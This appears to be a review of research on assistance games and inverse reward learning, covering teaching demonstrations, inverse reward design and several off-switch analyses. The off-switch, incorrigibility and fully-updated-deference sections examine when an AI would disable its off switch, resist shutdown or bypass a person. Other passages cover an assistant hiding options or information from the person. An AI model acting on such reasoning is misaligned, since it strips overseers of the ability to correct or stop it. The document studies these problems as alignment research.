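The expert assumed in standard IRL would maximise their own immediate reward, making two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples infers an average θ of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. It makes 50 of each only after seeing one of each.

A person with a θ of 0.49 values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If they make two staples, they get 1.02 at once and 45.90 from the robot's 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If they make one of each, they get 1.00 at once and 50 from the robot's 50 of each, for a total of 51. They give up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.10 on the robot's.

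The same comparison works for any θ. Two staples from the person lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51. The person is indifferent when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so 1 − θ = 51/92 and θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the boundary on the paperclip side is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between the two boundaries, the person should make one of each.

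The robot has no reason to change its replies. A choice of two staples now implies an average θ of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the best reply. A choice of one of each implies an average of 0.5, at which making 50 of each is worth 50 and making 90 of one kind is worth only 45. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

Expert demonstrations are therefore not always the best response to a robot that expects them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the expert assumption. The example shows only that teaching can increase the total reward. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises it from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because most people in the example have a clear enough preference for the robot to guess correctly anyway.

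### Instructive demonstrations

The gain was much larger in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation experiment. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then moved on its own. The reward of each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known point and weaker further away. Only the person knew the weights. The robot estimated them with maximum entropy IRL, assuming it was watching an expert.

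An expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, which teaches the robot little beyond where that square is. Because the robot matches feature totals, the person can teach it more by choosing a different path. They work out the totals that the robot would expect under the true weights, then pick a path with totals close to those, while still taking into account the reward along the way. In one example, the path visits both good areas on the map.

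Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. They used three measures, with lower values being better: the robot's regret, the divergence between the paths predicted by the true and inferred rewards, and the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Divergence | Squared distance |
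|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, instructive demonstrations cut regret by almost three-quarters but barely improved the estimated weights. The robot learned enough to act fairly well on that map without learning the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. If the robot assumes nearly random behaviour, it learns almost nothing from a demonstration. If it assumes near-perfect behaviour, many different rewards would lead to the same path, so the person cannot show it which one is right.

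Both players in this experiment are simulated, and the person knows exactly how the robot learns. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments with real people and found that they systematically change their behaviour when teaching a task, and that even standard IRL learns better from the changed behaviour. So people may teach usefully without first solving a game.

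### Agreeing on what actions mean

The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such coordination "may not be feasible in reality", because their reduction assumes that someone can program both players. They leave open how a person and a robot would arrive at matching policies independently.

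*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for a blue or red object by pressing a blue or red button. Pressing blue for blue seems natural, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both the person and the robot expect it. If they expect different things, the robot brings the wrong object every time. Both conventions are optimal, so neither player can choose between them just by working out the optimal policies.

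When a person encodes more information in their actions, the results can be worse if the robot misreads the code. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a person steering through a maze could ignore the maze and use their moves to spell out their reward function in binary. The robot could learn almost anything this way if it shared the person's code, but if their codes didn't match, there would be no limit on how badly it might do, and it could even end up minimising the person's reward. An ordinary demonstration carries less information, but it relies only on people more or less doing what they want.

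Fisac and colleagues used a model of human teaching from cognitive science to choose the policies. Their simulated person follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action includes its effect on what the robot will learn, and the robot interprets the person's actions accordingly. In one simulated kitchen, the person wants soup and the robot expects salad. The person waits at a moment when someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the robot infers that they want soup. A robot using standard IRL fails to infer this from the same actions.

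With four recipes and β at 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent with standard IRL. With β at 1, the rates fell to 29 and 24 per cent. The simulated person followed exactly the model the robot assumed, so these figures don't show how the robot would do with someone who teaches differently.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a convention can develop from ordinary behaviour. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third and the robot adds a fourth. One possible shape, the wide one, needs both new blocks at the side. The tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A perfectly rational person who ignores the robot puts their block at the side every time for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one.

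If the robot starts with a probability b that the person wants the wide shape, a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.2, the probability rises only to 1/3, so the robot still builds the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person can't get the wide shape, whatever they do.

But a person who wants the tall shape loses nothing by putting their block on top, which makes their goal unmistakable. If they always do this, a block at the side can only mean the wide shape. A robot that follows this reasoning can infer the goal with certainty from one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has an unambiguous signal that doesn't reduce the reward. The person and the robot must reason to the same depth, but they don't need to agree in advance.

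If one person in five wants the wide shape, and the robot knows this, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Robot expects ordinary building | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Person just builds | 80% | 60% |

The figure is 60 per cent because half of the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side, and the robot mistakes this for a signal.

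*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that, in every game with a shared reward, a robot that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour. If the person isn't teaching, the best robot is by definition one that expects ordinary behaviour, so expecting teaching can't improve the result. If the person then starts teaching the robot that expects ordinary behaviour, the result can't get worse, because teaching here means choosing actions that help that robot at least as much as before.

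Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 people in one of Ho and colleagues' experiments. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or carry a penalty. Some earned points only for their own route, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. The robot that treated demonstrations as ordinary behaviour inferred the reward at least as accurately as the one that treated them as teaching, even when people were trying to teach.

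One reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, which would still have left it ahead. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach instead of robots that make stronger assumptions about their teachers.

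Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects the person to teach it gives them more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, the robot does let people get the shape they want if they know how to ask for it, but those who don't know are worse off.

People seem to carry conventions over to machines. *The Convention Gap* (2026) studied a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, and compared the results of plays with what the hints' literal content would predict. Pairs of people beat that prediction by 26.2 percentage points, people with AI partners by 16.4 points, and pairs of AI systems not at all. Conventions may not explain the whole difference, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces a difference.

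If the same two players meet repeatedly, they could also learn to coordinate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let each player learn separately. The pair's total reward then approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best joint policy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee holds only if the person follows their algorithm too.

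### When the two see different things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives each player separate observations, which depend on the state and on both players' actions. Because θ is no longer the only private information, the reduction to a small POMDP fails, and finding an optimal pair of policies is as hard as in the general problem.

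Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant that fully shares the person's reward would ever limit what the person can see. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

An assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. Suppose it tries to install some software on a machine whose log is turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. With the log off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With the log on, they run it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns the log on, even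 though this reveals its failures.

An assistant that knows more than the person may have to hide things. In another example, the person sees a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system. It can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the versions that won't work, so that whichever one the person picks will work. Each removal takes information away, but a person who knows this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because everything left on it works.

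Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to take individual actions that interfere either. They expect interference to remain a problem in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant might also interfere with what the person sees to find out what they want. Suppose the person has to choose between two similar computers, both built around ordinary processors, and only slightly prefers one. They care much more about whether a computer is built for graphics chips, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for them. If the assistant makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine, the person's choice reveals this stronger preference. The person could have signalled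 it by choosing between the two ordinary machines, but only with a code agreed in advance. If both the person and the assistant can send messages, the assistant doesn't need to disguise a computer.

The last incentive comes from human error. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so a person who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4. With β at 1, a Boltzmann-rational person who reads the summary picks the better setting 98 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, they almost always choose correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Their average is 3.86, so the assistant should show them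 the summary.

The calculation by Emmons and colleagues depends entirely on the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. They explain that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation does not include length. Someone who read that one setting was better and simply chose it would do equally well with either document.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality the person could see and another the assistant might be able to see. The assistant could hide products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to making the choice itself. When the person was more rational, hiding a product still passed on some of what the assistant knew, but hiding too many wasted what the person knew. An assistant with no private information gained nothing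 by hiding products. The simulated person was again Boltzmann-rational, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

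## What does a machine gain by treating the true reward as unknown?

If a machine can learn nothing more about the reward and only tries to do well on average, uncertainty about the reward makes no difference, because the machine should act on the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. To gain anything from its uncertainty, a machine has to avoid outcomes whose reward is in doubt, or let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors studied avoidance with a method called inverse reward design, and correction with a model called the off-switch game.

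### A written reward as evidence

Most designers write a reward themselves instead of having a machine infer it. They test it in a few environments and revise it until the machine behaves well. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the machine should treat this written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it.

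In one example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later ends up somewhere with lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her reward function gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that treats this function as the true reward may drive straight into the lava.

Alice's reward function, called the proxy, is good evidence about dirt and grass. If she had got their values badly wrong, the robot would have misbehaved in testing. But the proxy is no evidence about lava, because any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy that leads the robot to earn more true reward in the environments she had in mind.

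Suppose that the reward of a path is w · φ, where φ counts features such as squares of grass and w gives their weights. Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the proxy's weights. A robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment M̃ produces paths with average features φ̃. The likelihood of the proxy is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that the person is choosing a reward function instead of an action, and β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

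P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ′) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ′ denotes the average features each proxy produces.

For example, suppose that the training map has two routes to the target, one over eight squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Alice could have written a proxy that leads the robot along either route, and she wrote the one that leads it over the dirt. Before seeing her choice, the robot considers it equally likely that every square gives a reward of −1 or that dirt gives −1 and grass gives −3. If grass gives −3, the dirt route totals −8 and the grass route −12, and with β at 0.5 Alice would choose the dirt proxy with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88. If every square gives −1, the totals are −8 and −4, and the probability is 0.12. The robot should now be 88 per cent sure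 that grass gives −3. Neither route crosses lava, so the robot learns nothing about the reward for lava.

Z(w) is easy to compute with only two proxies, but realistic problems have infinitely many, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what each one leads to. Z(w) also differs between candidate rewards, so the robot can't ignore it as a common factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up a random sample of proxies. The other uses the normalising constant from maximum entropy IRL, which amounts to running Alice's proxy in the training environment and treating the result as β expert demonstrations, where β is larger if the robot assumes Alice is a better designer.

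### Planning for the worst case

Knowing that it knows nothing about lava doesn't yet keep the robot out of it. If the prior for lava averages zero, a robot that maximises its average reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case:

best path = argmax over paths of [ min over sampled w of w · φ(path) ]

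Some of the sampled weights give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes round it. In a more cautious version, the robot takes the worst case separately at each step. This worked much better, probably because each sample then needs to give a low reward to only one kind of terrain, rather than all of them at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose one sampled reward function values two paths at 5 and 3, and another values them at 1 and 2. The worst cases are 1 and 2, so the robot takes the second path. Adding 10 to both of the second function's values doesn't change which path it favours, but the worst cases become 5 and 3, so the robot takes the first path. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely for this reason. The designer has to choose an outcome at which all the reward functions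 are set to the same value, and this choice determines what the robot does by default when it is unsure. In the tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in training.

The experiments used grid maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in testing. In one version, Alice left lava out of the reward. In another, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training, but in testing one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that takes the reward literally may go to the lava because one sensor reads it as the target. A robot using inverse reward design can't tell which sensor Alice meant to reward, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

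Two harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 numerical readings for each square. Alice fitted her reward either directly to the readings or to the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot. It did almost as well with raw readings as in the simple versions, but every method did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes classified lava as the target.

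Alice was simulated, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out, the robot must also know which proxies the designer could have chosen and how a robot would behave under each. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example. They expected robots to need to ask the designer further questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* develops. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as independent evidence, which made the designer's work easier and led to better behaviour.

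### The off-switch game

A robot that asks before acting gives people a chance to stop it. But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, the robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without asking the person, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

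A rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The result of waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

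Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Then the three options are worth

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the value of waiting would lie between the values of acting and switching off, so waiting could never beat both.

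People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2. That is still the best option, but it may not be if the robot is more confident:

| Robot's probability that U is +10 | Act | Switch off | Wait for a rational person | Wait for a person who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
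| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

With the person who errs, the robot should wait only if the probability it assigns to +10 is between 1/3 and 8/9. It should switch itself off below that range and act above it. A robot that is 99 per cent sure should therefore stop deferring to this person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the action, and π′(U) the slope of that curve. Waiting then beats the better of the other two options by

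σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

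If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several other models of human error, under which the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. But designers can't guarantee deference by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

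The result also assumes that asking does not reduce the robot's reward. In the table, the robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.2 by waiting for a rational person, so it would act if asking reduced its reward by more than 0.2. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to this assumption, or to the assumptions that the person is rational and that the game is played only once, can each make the robot stop deferring.

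### Orders that the robot can't explain

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives many orders and can ignore any of them. In each round of their simulations, the person orders one of ten actions, each described by ten features. The person knows how much each feature matters but makes Boltzmann-style errors. The robot infers the features' weights from all the orders so far.

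If a robot has the right model of the person and acts on its average estimate of the reward weights, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is optimal. Disobeying eventually helps most with people who make the most mistakes, although the robot also takes longer to learn from their orders.

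This apparent argument against off switches no longer holds if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot compares flats only by size and light. One flat is small and dark, one is average in both respects, and one is large and bright. No set of weights makes the average flat better than both of the others. If the person orders the robot to choose the average flat because it is near their mother, the robot can't explain the order and won't follow it, even if this is the first order it has received.

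In the simulations, robots with missing features could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to test whether its features are complete. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. After each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action with those weights. If its features are complete, the two actions should almost always match. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. When features were missing, this robot did better than one without the test, and when none were missing, it did just as well.

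The test works because the robot has no prior and uses the weights that best fit the orders. A wrong β only rescales those weights, so the robot tolerates it, but a Bayesian robot may not.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that whether a machine should calculate when to defer depends on how well its designers have identified what matters. He thinks designers have probably done this well enough for self-driving cars, and a person who suddenly has to take the wheel may drive worse than the car would. Where designers are less sure, he would have the machine simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

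### Errors that the robot doesn't consider

A robot playing the off-switch game treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about the reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this is desirable. Milli and colleagues argue that it is, while Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that it is a flaw because the robot may misinterpret the evidence.

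In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. This faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average value by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average value is negative.

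A shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty robot treats it only as information about θ, because the robot's reward function ranks the risky action above shutting down for either value of θ. If the command overrides the robot's decision, the person can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. Working robots take the safe action and faulty ones stop, so the average is 0.9. However, if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, it has a reason to do so.

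Rewarding robots for shutting down can make the working ones shut down too. Carey also considers setting this reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it even slightly worse off, and avoids the button if doing so would leave it even slightly better off.

One reply is that the faulty robot was too sure of the sign. Carey assumes that the robot expects fewer than one order in a hundred to be random. If it had also allowed a 1 per cent chance that the sign should be a minus, a shutdown command would have raised the probability of losing 50 from 0.5 per cent to about 50 per cent, and the robot would have stopped.

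But designers would have to anticipate every possible mistake and make the robot suitably uncertain about each one. Carey points out that the prior, the discount rate or the way the robot classifies actions could also be wrong, and that reasoning about all the possibilities is intractable. A shutdown button is for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on them. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could probably still be described as an assistance game.

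### Fully updated deference

Even a robot without bugs might stop deferring once it had learned enough. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot in the numerical example could instead disable the switch, learn U by watching the person, and then decide what to do, this would be worth 6. That is as much as it gets by waiting for a rational person, and more than the 3.2 it gets by waiting for someone who errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their model.

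Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Problem of fully updated deference* that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only while people know something about the reward that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can, it will act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. A machine that expects to reach this point also has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it can act on its better estimate later. Designers can't solve this by making the machine think that human behaviour is no evidence about the reward, because it would then have no reason to defer at all.

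None of this matters if the machine ends up with the right reward. Yudkowsky agrees that designers could simply let the machine learn if they had a prior that reliably led it there, but he thinks nobody knows how to write one. With any other prior, the machine would eventually resist correction just as it would if its designers had given it the wrong reward at the start, and it would also resist changes to the prior. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to listen to people about the colour but not about the paperclips.

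When Filan raised this objection, Hadfield-Menell replied that a machine that had done the inference correctly and removed its uncertainty wouldn't need an off switch. He added that the machine might always remain uncertain if people's preferences drift. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become perfectly rational maximisers in the limit.

This reply doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main point, which is about machines whose prior is wrong. But Hadfield-Menell regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. He said in 2021 that designing a system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction. The inference methods available at the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need to track. He saw this as a reason to invest in research on estimating uncertainty about what people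 value.

### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each of them private information and shows that the machine may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

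| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell from the question which code it has. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so they agree. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The assistant can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so they agree only if they have version 2.0. The four cases are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75.

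Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant does best to always ask if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but to run one type of code without asking if the person can see the whole number. An assistant that can tell the person everything it has observed can always defer, but in some games with limited messages, allowing one more possible message makes an assistant that always deferred almost never defer.

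In these examples, the person and the assistant share the same payoff, so the person is better off when the assistant bypasses them. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything the person wants, in which case a machine that avoids shutdown to maximise it is still a concern. They leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, concludes that deference should not depend on the same reward as the task. He proves that no single reward function can make a machine satisfy a standard list of conditions for accepting correction in every environment where it can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. Nayebi therefore gives the machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the task last. He proves that this machine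 accepts correction in Garber and colleagues' game. If accepting correction means always asking before it runs the code, the person in the file-deletion example gets 1 instead of 1.75.

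## What if people are still learning what they want?

In an assistance game, the person knows θ from the first step, and in the off-switch game they know what the robot's action is worth to them. But people often find out what they like only by trying it. Someone who has just moved to a town doesn't know which café they will prefer. Many of their early visits are experiments, so a machine that treats every visit as a sign of approval will misjudge their preferences.

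*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they want. It assumes that a true reward exists and never changes, but that neither the person nor the robot knows it at the start.

### The bandit game

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays a random reward from its own fixed distribution, and the player doesn't know which arm pays best on average. They have to divide their pulls between exploring arms they know little about and exploiting the one that looks best so far. Their regret is the gap between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm they pulled, added up over all pulls.

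In the assistive version, every round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what each pull paid.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payoff.

If the arms are cafés, the person names one each morning, the robot drives them there or to a different one, and only the person knows whether they enjoyed it.

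In the original assistance game, the robot only needed a belief about θ. Here it also has to track what the person has experienced, because a suggestion from someone who has tried every café is stronger evidence of what they want than a suggestion from someone who has tried two.

### Helping an expert and helping a learner

Suppose first that the person already knows the best arm but makes mistakes. In every round, they suggest arm i with a fixed probability fᵢ, and they suggest the best arm most often. The robot can then simply pull whichever arm has had the most suggestions so far. Chan and colleagues proved that its total expected regret is at most

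Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the worse arms

Here μᵢ is the average payoff of arm i, and μ* and f* belong to the best arm. In the proof, the probability that a worse arm still leads the count after t rounds shrinks exponentially with t, so the expected total number of wrong pulls is finite. If there are two cafés and the person names the better one 80 per cent of the time, the denominator is 0.2. The robot's expected loss is then at most that of five visits to the worse café, however many mornings the game lasts.

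Whatever strategy a player uses to learn a bandit from scratch, there are payoffs for which their regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. A robot that helps a learner faces the same limit, since it never knows more about the payoffs than a player who sees the payoff from every round.

A more modest goal is consistency, meaning that the average regret per round tends to zero. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can achieve this with any noisily greedy person, one who is most likely to suggest the arm with the highest average payoff so far. Such a person may never return to a good arm that did badly at first. The robot therefore sets aside rounds for pulling each arm, say rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for one arm and rounds 20, 200, 2,000 and so on for another. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often.

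The person can see the rewards from these extra pulls but the robot can't, so only the person learns from them directly. As the person's estimate of each arm's average reward approaches the true value, they come to suggest the best arm most often. The extra pulls never stop, but they become so rare that the average reward lost to them per round approaches zero.

A robot that assumes the learner is an expert doesn't try options extra times, so it can keep choosing the worse one forever. Suppose the person's usual café is always worth 0.6, while a new one is worth 1 on 80 per cent of mornings and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.8. A greedy person tries the new café once. If that visit is worth 0, as it is one time in five, they go back to suggesting the usual café. By the third morning at the latest, the usual café has the most suggestions and the robot takes them there. They learn nothing more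 about the new café, so they keep suggesting the usual one and lose an average of 0.2 a morning indefinitely.

A greedy person would get stuck even without the robot. Someone who occasionally picks a café at random would eventually try the new one again on their own, but this robot would usually overrule them because it treats the random pick as a mistake. Counting suggestions cancels out an expert's mistakes because they are independent of one another, but a learner's mistakes can perpetuate themselves by affecting what the learner experiences next.

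### Suggestions that reveal payoffs

Better learners are not always easier to help. Chan and colleagues showed this with a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, for arms that pay either 0 or 1. The person suggests the last arm again if it paid 1, and otherwise suggests another arm at random. On their own, they would never settle on one arm. With two cafés that are good on 80 and 60 per cent of mornings, they would spend a third of their mornings at the worse one, however long they continued.

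But with the right robot, this strategy works as well as any other. Suppose the robot took the person to café A yesterday. They suggest A again today if the visit was good, and somewhere else if it was bad. The robot can therefore work out every reward and follow the best bandit strategy itself, so the pair's regret is as low as that of an ideal player who sees the rewards.

The robot in this proof treats the person's suggestions only as reports on the last payoff, not as advice. The proof would work equally well if the person suggested arm 1 after every good payoff and arm 0 after every bad one, though that would be a senseless way to play alone. As with the codes in assistance games, the robot has to know which rule the person is following.

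Whatever the rule, the suggestions have to contain enough information to pick out the best arm. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another, and picking out one of N equally likely arms takes log₂ N bits. Chan and colleagues proved that if the robot pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t), then the mutual information between the best arm and the suggestions so far is at least

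(1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about how often a guess must be wrong when the guesser has limited information. With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, the suggestions must provide at least 8 bits. With four arms, the bound never exceeds 1 bit, so it is a weak requirement in small games.

The person can't pass on information they don't have, so they must also learn at least this much from their own experience. A robot that always pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best may never give them that experience.

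### Simulated learners and real ones

Chan and colleagues tested these results in games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a randomly drawn probability, and 0 otherwise. A neural network with a memory controlled the robot. They trained the network by trial and error in simulated games, scoring it on the rewards but never showing it what they were.

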